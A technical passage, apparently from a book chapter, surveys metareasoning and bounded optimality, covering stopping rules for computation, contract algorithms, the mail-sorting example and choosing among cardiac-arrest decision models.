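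In a second version, with different findings and a greater loss from delaying treatment for hypovolemia, Protos stopped after 89 seconds and again recommended treating for hypovolemia. This time an instant exact calculation would have favoured treating for heart failure and been worth 0.23. Protos recommended the wrong treatment, but its recommendation was worth 0.21, more than the 0.18 for the complete calculation with its actual delay.

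*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a 1991 paper by Horvitz and the physician Geoffrey Rutledge, describes how Protos computes for less time when delay is more harmful. For a patient with either congestive heart failure or hypovolemia, the program computed for 115 seconds. It stopped after 30 seconds when the patient's blood pressure was lower, which made delay more harmful.

Greater urgency did not always shorten the computation. In the second version of the heart case, doubling the rate at which the benefit of treating heart failure declined lengthened it from 89 to 113 seconds. Horvitz and Rutledge explain that a moving threshold can stay between the bounds as they narrow, so each further step seems worthwhile and the program can keep computing while the patient's prospects get worse. The program can also stop too early. In the run that stopped at 89 seconds, the estimated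 value of further computation became positive again at 120 seconds, too far ahead for the program to detect.

The comparison with 865 seconds makes Protos look better than it should because, as Horvitz and Rutledge acknowledge, other exact algorithms could solve these networks faster than bounded conditioning could finish. The thesis also assumes larger losses from delay than most medical situations involve, because the networks available in 1990 were too small to need such careful control. The cases show that the method works as intended and that its advice depends heavily on how much harm delay causes. They don't measure how much the method would help across the range of patients a hospital sees.

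### When the quality curve is unknown

The stopping formula can do harm if the agent has the wrong value for k. In the original example, an agent that believes k is 0.1 computes for 9.16 seconds. If k is really 0.05, the net value is about 0.001, although stopping after 4.46 seconds would have given 0.02. If k is really 0.04, the net value is −0.06, which is worse than if the agent had acted at once.

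*Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, a 1999 paper by Michael Horsch and David Poole that went online in 2013, tries to use earlier problems to estimate how much improvement remains. The algorithm it controls solves influence diagrams. It starts with a policy that ignores every observation, then lets the action depend on one more observation at a time. The value of the current policy is known throughout, but the gain from the next step is not. The value may stop rising for a while, because two observations can be useful only in combination, like the two assessments of the porch.

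Horsch and Poole ran the algorithm on 100 small random influence diagrams and fitted a formula for the value of the best policy:

estimated best value = 0.133 + 0.842 × current value + 0.175 × H

H is high when a likely situation has two actions of nearly equal value, which suggests that further refinement might help. Subtracting the current value from H gives the improvement still available. The method divides this improvement equally among all the possible refinements and compares one share with the cost of the next step. The agent therefore doesn't stop refining just because one step brings no improvement.

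They tested the formula on 16 much larger problems, in which a robot with four sensors has ten moves to reach a goal in a maze. Thirty refinements took 20.6 minutes on average. Two of the problems had a known best value of 1, the maximum possible. Their estimates began at about 0.33 and ended at 1.07 and 1.08.

The formula tends to overestimate what is left to gain, so it can keep the agent computing too long. In the one plotted example, which has a rising penalty for computation, the best time to stop was after 3 refinements, but an agent using the formula would have continued until 10. Fitting a formula to 40 smaller mazes reduced this to 6, still twice the best number.

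### How hard optimal metareasoning is

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) asked how hard it is to make the stopping decision perfectly. They studied MDPs in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. At each step, the agent either follows its current policy or pauses to let a planning algorithm run a little longer. Pausing adds to the cost and may also change the situation. For instance, a sandstorm may reach a Mars rover while it pauses to plan.

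This choice is itself an MDP, in which each state combines the state of the world with the complete internal state of the planning algorithm. Lin and colleagues proved that solving this larger MDP takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planner to the end. They also proved that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally expect that using many processors at once cannot dramatically speed up the solution of such problems.

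The proof of P-completeness takes any MDP of this kind and adds a chain of states before its starting state. Thinking carries no penalty in these added states, and the chain is long enough for the planner to finish before the agent reaches the original starting state. The best way to alternate between thinking and acting then includes an optimal policy for the original MDP, so finding it must be at least as hard as solving that MDP.

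Deciding perfectly when to stop planning takes polynomial time, but considerably longer than solving the original problem, so it does not help an agent in a hurry and brings back the regress. The agent may also have to run the planner to the end to set up the larger MDP, which would leave no stopping decision to make. Finally, both proofs assume that the agent knows in advance how the planner will progress.

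The allocation problem can be even harder when there are several possible plans and a deadline. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that has several outline plans but doesn't know for certain how long each will take to work out or carry out. They proved that dividing planning time among the outlines to finish before the deadline is NP-hard. In their tests, a faster approximate method did almost as well as a search that took far more computation.

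Lin and colleagues also used an approximation. Their method uses a planner that maintains an upper bound on the cost of each action. The method assumes that the next round of planning will lower each bound by no more than the last one did, and that the agent will then act without planning again. They tested it on a 100-by-100 grid with winds, averaging over 1,000 runs. In the simplest version, the method beat every fixed schedule they tried, at every cost of thinking and acting. In a version where both thinking and acting had high costs in the starting square, the agent learned to move away quickly and do most of its planning elsewhere.

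The method did poorly where wind pushed the agent away from the goal while it was planning. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and never again was nearly optimal there, but with this method the agent sometimes paused repeatedly to plan and drifted into places that were hard to escape. Looking several rounds ahead did not help in the experiments because prediction errors accumulated.

### Learned performance profiles

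*Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) replaces these assumptions about progress with performance profiles learned from experience. The profiles depend on the planner's progress, such as the number of searches so far, and on the problem, such as how often actions fail and the penalty for time spent planning. A neural network learns from thousands of solved problems whether to plan for another step or carry out the current plan. This decision doesn't require knowing how good the current plan is, which many MDP planners estimate only roughly until they finish.

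The network also adjusts a setting of the planner that trades accuracy for speed. High values produce an imperfect plan quickly, and zero allows the planner to reach the best plan eventually. When time is short, the agent can therefore plan more roughly as well as stop sooner.

Budd and colleagues used two kinds of problem, a race track and a search for undersea treasure. The treasure search is hard for a simple stopping rule because finding a better treasure can suddenly raise the plan's value after a long period of little progress. Each problem allowed up to 20 planning steps, with a penalty per step drawn at random between 0 and 10. For each method, they trained eight networks from different random starting points and tested them on 1,000 new problems.

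In both settings, the full system had a lower average cost of planning and acting than two alternatives that estimated the quality of the current plan. One used the midpoint of the planner's bounds, which was often inaccurate. The other evaluated the plan properly at every step, but this added 50 to 100 per cent to the cost of planning, so it learned to stop very early. Removing the facts about the problem made the results worse in both settings. Removing information about the planner's progress made almost no difference on the race track, which suggests that in some domains a description of the problem is enough to decide how long to plan.

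As the penalty for thinking time increased, the learned policy stopped sooner and chose rougher settings, consistent with the stopping formula. However, it was tested only on problems from the same generator as the training problems. The totals also leave out the computation used for training, so the method suits an agent that will face many similar decisions.

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained agents to make a simpler choice between reacting at once and planning first. The choice depended partly on how uncertain a fast reactive policy was. As that policy improved with practice, the agents planned less often.

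Similar methods now control how long language models reason before they answer. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), the utility of stopping is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a fixed penalty for each token (piece of text) the model has used. This is the linear cost of delay with tokens in place of seconds. The method first learns to predict the outcomes of stopping at different points, then fits a stopping rule to a particular penalty. The predictions therefore still work when the penalty changes, much as k stays the same in the stopping formula when c doubles.

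*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses training to change the quality curve rather than predicting it. Language models were trained with randomly chosen limits on reasoning so that they would have a useful answer whenever they were stopped. These models did better than models trained with a common alternative method, both at the full limit and when stopped early.

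All these methods need a signal related to decision quality. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves that a planner's own measure of progress may not be enough. The paper studies agents that refine an action by repeatedly lowering its predicted cost in a learned model of the world. The predicted cost can keep falling after the agent's real chance of success has started to decline. Two problems can have identical predicted costs at every step but different best stopping points. A rule based only on those costs must stop at the same point in both, so it loses some chance of success in at least one. The proof covers an idealised agent that uses the same amount of planning at every step.

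### Planning while the world moves on

The stopping formula counts waiting only as a loss. An agent that can do useful work while it computes loses less by waiting. If that work made up for half the loss in the more urgent of Horvitz and Breese's two cases, c would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, and the best stopping time would rise from 2.23 to 9.16 seconds.

*PACE* (2026) uses this by letting a robot plan its next actions while it carries out the current one. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) does something similar when a robot finds a problem partway through a task. Suppose a phone is blocking the container where the robot was going to put mugs. A large AI model works out a correction while the robot keeps moving groceries to a cupboard, since the phone doesn't affect that part of the plan. The benefit depends on correctly identifying which steps are unaffected.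 If one of those steps fails while the model is still planning, the robot discards the correction and plans again from the new situation.

Waiting can also change which plan is best, as it does for a traveller whose connections leave at fixed times. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) describes plans that cover every possible starting time. An agent with such a plan can look up how much later it would arrive if it spent another minute searching for a better one. This gives the agent a cost of delay that can vary from minute to minute, so it doesn't have to assume a constant c.

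## A mail-sorting machine and the best program for limited hardware

An agent that decides when to stop computing as it runs spends some of its time on that decision. A designer can avoid this by settling the trade-off between speed and quality before the agent runs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Russell and Subramanian, shows how to do this for a machine that sorts mail. The machine scans the address on each letter, reads the postal code and sends the letter to a bin. It jams if the next letter arrives before it has sorted or rejected the current one. Slower recognition programs read more accurately, but the time between letters varies, so the designer has to choose which programs the machine should run and in what order.

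### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent as a program l running on a machine M. At each time step, the machine receives an observation, runs the program for a limited number of instructions and produces an action, which may be to do nothing yet. The value V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that then happens in the environment E, so it already includes any harm from slow answers. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, V is the expected value over the possible ones. A bounded-optimal program is

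l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

A perfectly rational agent instead responds to observations in the best possible way, even if no program could respond that quickly. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right moves but lose on time. The bounded-optimal chess program for a particular computer is the one that scores the most points on average with the clock running. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a PC with eight megabytes of memory, for which they had not yet identified this program.

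Good's type II rationality applies to each decision, whereas bounded optimality applies only to the whole program. A program that follows a fixed routine and never reasons about its own computations can therefore be bounded optimal, if no other program for that machine does better on average. Russell and Subramanian compare this change of focus from decisions to programs to a shift in moral philosophy from judging individual acts by their consequences to judging general rules.

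To make proofs possible, they restricted both the machine and the environment. Their machine runs a fixed list of recognisers in order on each letter. Each recogniser has a known running time t and decision quality q. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine follows the best recogniser that has finished. Each letter is a separate problem, so the program that does best on an average letter also does best overall.

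### Fixed deadlines, steady costs and random deadlines

In this constructed example, the machine has a fast, a medium and a slow recogniser. They take 1, 2 and 4 seconds and have qualities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.

If the deadline is always the same, the best program runs only the most accurate recogniser that can finish in time. With 3.5 seconds between letters, that is the medium one. Running the fast recogniser first would add nothing, because the machine would not use its answer.

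A single recogniser is also best when each second of delay reduces the value of an answer by a fixed amount c. The designer should choose the one with the highest q − ct, which is the slow recogniser if c is below 0.075, the medium one if c is between 0.075 and 0.15, and the fast one if c is higher. At c = 0.05, the slow recogniser is worth 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Running all three would give the same answer after seven seconds instead of four, reducing the value to 0.55.

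A random deadline changes the result. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive after 1.5, 3.5 or 8 seconds. The arrival time is unknown in advance, but a sensor detects the letter just in time for the machine to act on its best answer so far. If the machine has no answer yet, it scores 0.

| Recognisers run | 1.5 s | 3.5 s | 8 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
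| Medium | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Fast, medium | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Fast, slow | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Medium, slow | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The best single recogniser scores 0.60 and the full sequence scores 0.75. The sequence gives an early answer in case the next letter comes soon, then replaces it with better ones if there is time. The time spent on the early answer lowers the score only if it makes a later recogniser miss the deadline. If the score fell steadily with delay, every second spent on the early answer would lower it.

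In this example, the sequence does as well as a machine that knows each deadline in advance, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If the middle deadline were 2.5 seconds, the sequence would finish running the medium recogniser too late and score 0.70, while a machine that knew the deadlines could still score 0.75.

The value of a sequence is easy to calculate one recogniser at a time. Each one adds its improvement in quality, multiplied by the probability that it finishes before the deadline:

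0.60 × 1 + 0.15 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.75

Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best sequence that runs from faster, less accurate recognisers to slower, more accurate ones. Even in that order, forty recognisers allow more than a trillion sequences. Their algorithm avoids checking them all by filling in a table with the best value of any sequence that ends with a given recogniser at a given time. It computes each entry from earlier ones. The work grows with n²L, where n is the number of recognisers and L is their total running time. For forty recognisers that take 1 to 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps, and the algorithm finishes them before the first letter arrives.

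The numerical example in their paper does not show the advantage of a sequence. It has three rules with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and a deadline equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. Running all three in sequence gives a score of 0.25, the same as running the five-second rule alone.

The results for random deadlines also depend on the machine receiving a warning signal. Without one, it would have to choose when to act and risk being too late, just as a researcher who keeps improving a paper risks a rival publishing first. Russell and Subramanian do not address that case.

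### The simulated mail sorter

An existing sorter used a single neural network on a chip, and Russell and Subramanian simulated what a sequence of networks could add. They gave the simulated machine forty networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network taking t seconds had an accuracy of 1 − exp(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent for one second, 83 per cent for two and 99 per cent for five. The machine could also reject a letter immediately.

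The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most utility per second when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7 per cent more than the single network on the same hardware. When letters arrived slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them. If the next letter came unexpectedly soon, it already had a rough reading of the current one.

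Two rules of thumb did worse. One chose a network that would finish in 90 per cent of cases, which was too cautious when the average gap was three seconds or less. The other chose a network that would finish in half of all cases and fell far behind once the average gap exceeded five seconds. In another test, the gaps became more variable while their average stayed at 20 seconds. The best sequence was almost unaffected, and its lead over the best single network grew.

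The 7 per cent depends on an assumed accuracy curve that is nearly flat after the first few seconds, so it is weak evidence about a real sorting office. The model also treats every letter as equally hard to read. The proof shows that the sequence is the best among fixed lists of recognisers, a much smaller class than all the programs a chip could run. A program that first checked the handwriting briefly and then picked a suitable recogniser might do better, and later work on robots uses selectors of this kind, trained in advance.

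### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A slightly faster chip can change which program is best, so an exact proof may have to be redone for every new machine. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

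V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times as fast. The program passes the test if one fixed increase in speed lets it match any rival on all sufficiently complex problems. A program that always needs a chip three times as fast as its best rival's passes, but one that needs ten times the speed for problems of size 10, a hundred times for size 100, and so on without limit fails.

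The definition allows the program a faster machine rather than more time because these programs choose their own running time. For an ordinary problem, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, the definition reduces to the usual notion of an optimal algorithm. The weaker standard is useful only if k is small, because a post office can't use a sorter that needs a chip a thousand times as fast.

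### Turning a fixed time budget into an interruptible program

Some algorithms, called contract algorithms, need a time limit set in advance. A route planner given eight seconds might choose a map just detailed enough to take the full eight, and so have no route if interrupted after seven. In 1991, Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeping the answer from the last completed run.

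These runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. An agent interrupted just before the fifteenth second has the answer from the four-second run, so it has used almost 15 seconds to get what a planner that knew the deadline could have had in 4. In general, the run of length 2^n finishes at time 2^(n+1) − 1. Just before then, the longest finished run is 2^(n−1), and the ratio of elapsed time to useful time is

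(2^(n+1) − 1) / 2^(n−1) = 4 − 1/2^(n−1)

The ratio of elapsed time to the length of the longest finished run approaches 4 but never reaches it. At the worst moments, about half of the elapsed time has gone into the unfinished run, a quarter into the longest finished run and a quarter into all the earlier ones. On a machine four times as fast, once the first run has finished, the agent would therefore always have an answer from a run that did at least as much work as a planner that knew the deadline could do on the original machine.

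If each run is b times as long as the last, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1). This limit is smallest at b = 2, where it equals 4, and it is 4.5 at b = 1.5 or b = 3.

No irregular schedule can beat 4 either. Let T_i be the time when run i finishes, and suppose some schedule of increasing runs keeps the ratio at or below a number r that is less than 4. An interruption just before run i + 1 finishes leaves run i as the longest, so T_(i+1) ≤ r × (T_i − T_(i−1)). Now let g_i = T_(i+1)/T_i, the factor by which the total time grows. Dividing by T_i gives g_i ≤ r − r/g_(i−1), and therefore

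g_(i−1) − g_i ≥ g_(i−1) + r/g_(i−1) − r ≥ 2√r − r

The right-hand side is positive whenever r is below 4, so the growth factor would have to fall by at least this amount with every run and eventually drop below 1. This is impossible because total time only increases. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve 4.

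A forecast of the interruption can improve on this. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes schedules that use forecasts but still guarantee a ratio of 4 if the forecast is wrong. If the agent has a single predicted time, it can scale all the runs so that one finishes then, which reduces the ratio to 2 when the prediction is correct. However, an interruption even slightly earlier can raise the ratio to almost 4. With two possible times, the best guarantee is about 2.83, and with three it is about 3.17. If the agent knows only the probabilities of different times, it can always achieve an average-case ratio as close as it likes to 2.77. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the approach to forecasts that improve while the agent is working, and computes a new schedule each time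 a better forecast arrives.

An agent can use the same schedule to choose between models. If it can build models of any size, it could solve one that takes one second, then one that takes two, then one that takes four, without estimating the value of each refinement. The fast, medium and slow recognisers in the mail example already form such a schedule. The agent's loss depends on how quality improves with time. With the curve 1 − exp(−0.1t) from the stopping problem, a model that takes 40 seconds has a quality of 0.98, while one that takes 10 seconds has a quality of only 0.63.

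Russell and Subramanian use doubling to build what they call a universal program. It runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, then four, and so on. In their three-rule example, it runs the two-second rule twice and then the seven-second rule. On the original machine, this sequence scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine reaches 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven, so the universal program on the faster machine is ahead whenever the deadline comes.

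When there is a warning signal, the universal program needs no information about when deadlines tend to fall. When delay has a steady cost instead, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian use Simon's satisficing, so the program accepts the first answer at least as good as the answer from a program designed for that cost, which means someone still has to know the cost of delay.

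### Can anyone find the best program?

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, calls bounded optimality the right goal for agent design but raises two problems. First, the designer has to specify which problems the agent is likely to face, and it is not obvious how. Second, even when those problems are specified, finding the best program is usually intractable. "We have shifted the burden of rationality to the designer," Das writes, "but the burden still exists." Schut and Wooldridge note that the difficulty arises even in Tileworld, a simple test environment in which an agent moves around a grid to reach holes that appear and disappear.

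Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, replies that a best program must exist, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs. Researchers can then start by finding the best programs for very restricted machines and environments. This makes bounded optimality a coherent goal, unlike perfect rationality, which no real machine can achieve. Knowing that a best program exists doesn't make it easier to find, and the search was manageable for the mail sorter only because its programs were short lists of ready-made parts.

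A better reply, which Das also gives, is that the designer solves the problem once and the agent benefits every time it acts. In the constructed mail example, the sequence gains 0.15 per letter over the best single recogniser. If designing it took effort equal in value to 15,000 correctly sorted letters, the gains would make up for that effort after 100,000 letters, or about five days of continuous running. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents with limited computation, which can benefit from building something now that helps with later decisions. The argument fails for someone who faces an unusual decision only once.

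The need to know the environment is a harder problem. Suppose someone speeds up the feeder in the mail example, so that the deadlines become 0.9, 2.5 and 6.5 seconds. The full sequence, which was the best program before the change, would then score 0.45, and dropping the fast recogniser would raise the score to 0.55.

Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who trains a recogniser for each possible running time and estimates its quality from examples. If each recogniser is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and each quality estimate is within e of the truth, the resulting program is at most ε + 2e worse than the best one. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate the best one. With ε = 0.01 and e = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.05. This result assumes that the running times and the pattern of deadlines are known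 and that the letters keep coming from the same source.

Das proposes testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible and using the best one known, without waiting for a proof that nothing better exists. He adds that an agent with many jobs may need a program that is not the best for any one of them, because the jobs all share the same computing power. Russell and Subramanian note that if an agent learns while it works and its program is too small to cover everything it will meet, the program may have no single best version. The agent would then have to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances change.

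## Cardiac arrest and the choice among stored models

The designer of the mail sorter chose one program in advance and ran it on every letter. Medical emergencies vary more than letters do, so a hospital may want several models. Xiang and Poh (1999), in *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making*, proposed storing models of the same problem at different levels of detail and having a program pick one when a patient arrives, based on the urgency of the case. Their example is cardiac arrest, in which the brain may receive no blood and damage becomes likely after about five minutes. The proposal relies on knowing how good each stored model's advice is, but Xiang and Poh do not explain how to measure that.

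### Two forms of the same diagram

An ordinary influence diagram can represent a decision that unfolds over time if the modeller copies the whole diagram for every time step. This becomes unmanageable when the model includes both fast and slow processes. Aliferis and Cooper (1995), in *A new formalism for temporal modeling in medical decision-support systems*, illustrate the problem with a test for a thyroid tumour. The hormones in the test affect each other within minutes, but the radiation that can cause the tumour acts over years. A model that represents everything minute by minute needs about 11 million variables. Using minute-by-minute steps only for the hormones, and only for the half hour of the test, reduces this to 22. A third version, which keeps the measurements of just one hormone and classifies their pattern as normal or abnormal, needs 10.

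Aliferis and Cooper wrote their models in two forms. The condensed form describes each variable once, and a program expands it into a deployed form with a copy for each time step. Their models were belief networks. Xiang and Poh added decisions and utilities and named the result a time-critical dynamic influence diagram. Its condensed form has seven parts:

- a master time sequence, which lists all the time steps
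- the decision variables
- the chance variables, which are the uncertain events
- the utility functions
- instantaneous arrows, which connect variables within a time step
- time-lag arrows, which run from one time step to a later one
- the probabilities of each chance variable, given the variables that point to it

Each variable also has its own time sequence, which contains some or all of the steps in the master sequence. If the master sequence is ⟨1, 2, 3, 4⟩ and a variable X has the sequence ⟨1, 3⟩, the model represents X as uncertain only at steps 1 and 3.

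A program converts the condensed form to the deployed form as follows:

1. It copies the diagram, without the time-lag arrows, once for each step in the master sequence.
2. For each time-lag arrow, it connects the first variable in every step to the second variable in the next step.
3. Where a variable's own sequence omits a step, it assumes that the variable keeps its last value. In the example, X₂ equals X₁ and X₄ equals X₃.
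4. It deletes barren nodes, which have no arrows leading out of them and so cannot affect the utility.
5. It fills in the probabilities for the variables that remain.

The program then adds a node that combines the utilities from all the steps, and a standard algorithm finds the best policy. Doctors and engineers work only with the condensed form. They can produce a coarser model by shortening a time sequence, without redrawing anything.

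### The cardiac-arrest model

Xiang and Poh took their medical problem from Ngo, Haddawy and Helwig, who had described it in detail a few years earlier in *A Theoretical Framework for Context-Sensitive Temporal Probability Model Construction* (1995). In that account, the doctor sees only the heart's rhythm, on an electrocardiogram. The rhythm determines whether blood reaches the brain. A longer time without blood flow, called the period of anoxia, makes brain damage more likely and more severe. The doctor can give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), shock the heart with a defibrillator, or use one of three drugs.

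Ngo and colleagues distinguish seven rhythms, two states of blood flow, seven periods of anoxia and four levels of brain damage, which allows up to 7 × 2 × 7 × 4 = 392 combinations at each time step. Xiang and Poh's version has three steps, one minute apart. With the same values, it would allow up to 392³, or about 60 million, histories before counting treatments. The number of possible histories grows quickly as detail is added, although a good algorithm does not list them all.

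Ngo and colleagues' program predicts the effects of a given treatment plan. One patient starts in ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that pumps no blood, and receives epinephrine at steps 0 and 2 and a shock at step 2. For step 3, the program predicts a 41 per cent chance of a normal rhythm and a 44 per cent chance of asystole (no heartbeat). A second patient has nearly drowned and has been without blood flow to the brain for five minutes. After CPR and epinephrine, this patient has a predicted 16 per cent chance of mild brain damage.

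### Dropping brain damage and skipping a minute

Xiang and Poh simplify the cardiac-arrest model in two ways. The first is to remove the brain damage variable, which they suggest for a massive heart attack because they think the doctor need not consider brain damage in that case. This leaves at most 98 combinations per step instead of 392. Removing one variable can also make others barren. If the period of anoxia affects the utility only through brain damage, it has no effect once that variable is removed, so the program can delete it too.

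The same simplification would be dangerous for the patient who nearly drowned, who has a 16 per cent chance of brain damage. A model that omits brain damage rates a treatment that restores blood flow now the same as one that restores it three minutes later, if both lead to the same chance of survival.

The second simplification changes every time sequence from ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ to ⟨1, 3⟩. The doctor can then plan treatments only for minutes 1 and 3, even if the rhythm changes at minute 2. The probabilities also have to change, because each step now covers two minutes. In the model of Ngo and colleagues, untreated fibrillation turns into asystole within one minute with a probability of 0.15. If the fibrillation otherwise continues and asystole never reverses, the probability over two minutes is 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28. Leaving it at 0.15 would make waiting look much safer than it is.

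### Finding the best model for each time budget

With two simplifications, the library already has four models: the full one, one for each simplification, and one with both. Earlier researchers had mostly left the choice between such models to medical experts. Xiang and Poh wanted a program to make it. Let u*(m) be the highest expected utility that model m yields and t(m) its solve time, which the program estimates from the size of each time step and the number of steps. With a steady cost of delay c, their rule is to choose the model with the highest

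u*(m) − c × t(m)

Their printed formula subtracts the solve time itself, without a factor such as c to convert it into utility.

Xiang and Poh call this approach "intractable" without saying why. The likely reason is that, as with the commuter's two models, finding u*(m) requires solving m, so a program would have to solve every model for a new patient before choosing one.

Their substitute moves that work to an earlier time. A knowledge base stores the models with their quality and solve times. For each time budget t, the program looks up Q(t), the highest quality of any model that it can solve within t. It then subtracts the cost of waiting that long and chooses the budget with the highest net value:

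net value of budget t = Q(t) − cost of waiting for t

The value of computation for extending a budget from t₀ to t is Q(t) − Q(t₀), minus the added cost of waiting.

The substitute picks the same model as the original rule because the best budget always equals some model's solve time. If the best budget were longer than the chosen model's solve time, a shorter budget would allow the same model with less delay. The substitute is faster only because the values of u*(m) are ready before the patient arrives.

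In this constructed example, the library contains three models. Model A omits brain damage, model B skips a minute, and model C is the full model, which also serves as the reference model. In the reference model, the advice from A, B and C is worth 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74, respectively.

| Model | Solve time | Value of advice | Net value at 0.01 per minute | Net value at 0.03 per minute | Net value at 0.20 per minute |
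|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 min | 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.585 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 min | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| C | 4 min | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.06 |

If the loss from delay is 0.03 per minute, B is the best choice. Going from A (half a minute) to B (one minute) gains 0.08 in quality and loses 0.015 to delay. Going from B to C (four minutes) gains 0.06 and loses 0.09. C is best when the loss per minute is below 0.06/3 = 0.02, and A is best when it is above 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. If the doctor has to act within three minutes, C takes too long, so the program should choose B even when the loss from delay is almost zero.

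Xiang and Poh report no experiment, give no solve times or utilities for the cardiac-arrest models, and do not compare their method with always using the same model. They also let users modify the chosen model before solving it, after which the stored figures may no longer apply. They were already adapting the approach to head injuries at a Singapore hospital. Poh and Xiang (2002) extended the method to choose an algorithm as well as a model, and applied it to a time-critical medical problem. Xiang and Poh (2006), in *A Knowledge-Based Modeling System for Time-Critical Dynamic Decision-Making*, described a prototype that constructs a model for cardiac arrest.

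### Why a model should not grade its own advice

The example above measures the utility of all three models' advice in C, and this choice of measure matters a great deal. Xiang and Poh do not say which model they use to measure utility. They define u*(m) as the maximum expected utility that m yields, which most readers would take to mean the utility m predicts for the plan it recommends.

Suppose that A predicts 0.80 for its plan, B predicts 0.70 and C predicts 0.74. With a penalty of 0.03 per minute of delay, the net values are now 0.785, 0.67 and 0.62, so the program chooses A. It would choose A whatever the penalty, because A has both the highest prediction and the shortest solve time. The program therefore no longer responds to urgency, which was the purpose of having a library. A's plan is actually worth 0.585 after the delay, compared with 0.65 for B's.

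A's high prediction could arise as follows. Suppose that surviving unharmed is worth 1, surviving with brain damage 0.5 and dying 0. Under A's plan, 80 per cent of patients survive, but half of the survivors have brain damage. A cannot represent the damage, so it predicts 0.80 when the true value is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. Under C's plan, 78 per cent survive and only 8 per cent of all patients survive with damage, for a value of 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.74. A would score C's plan at 0.78 and reject it. (These survival rates are invented and far too high. Ngo and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 10 per cent of resuscitation attempts led to survival without brain damage.)

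Omitting a harm always makes a model's predictions too high, but it changes the plan only if the harm depends on the treatment. If every survivor of a massive heart attack had the same degree of brain damage, A could still recommend the right treatment while overstating its value. A prediction alone therefore doesn't show which kind of omission the model contains.

Experiments with planning programs show the same problem. In *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2014) studied simplified MDPs that ignore some of the possible outcomes of each action. If an ignored outcome occurs, the agent plans again. In one set of ten problems, a car travels through a road network where any move may cause a flat tyre and only some places have a spare. Tyres never go flat in the optimistic simplified model and always go flat in the pessimistic one. With the optimistic model,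 the car reached its destination in 60 trials on the first problem, in 15, 4 and 2 trials on the next three, and in none on the remaining six. With the pessimistic model, it reached its destination in 100 trials on every problem.

The optimistic model predicts that the car will always arrive without stopping for a tyre change, but its plans usually leave the car stranded. Ranking the two models by their own predictions would therefore favour the optimistic one. Pineda and Zilberstein avoid this by calculating the expected cost of each model's plans in the original problem, including the effects of replanning. On a simulated race track with 34,991 states, the best model with one outcome per action raised the expected cost by 14 to 29 per cent over the optimum, compared with 1 to 7 per cent for the best model with up to two outcomes.

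To grade A's plan the same way, a program fixes the plan's actions and calculates their expected utility in C. It may first have to fill in missing actions. B, for example, has no action for minute 2, so someone has to decide whether the doctor continues the previous treatment or does nothing.

Comparing plans by their scores in C is useful only if C's details are roughly right, because no plan can score higher in C than C's own. If C's probabilities are poor, B's plan might be better for real patients, but the comparison could not show it.

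### The optimizer's curse

Self-grading would be misleading even if no model left out anything important. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are correct on average. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose estimates are too high as well as options that are good.

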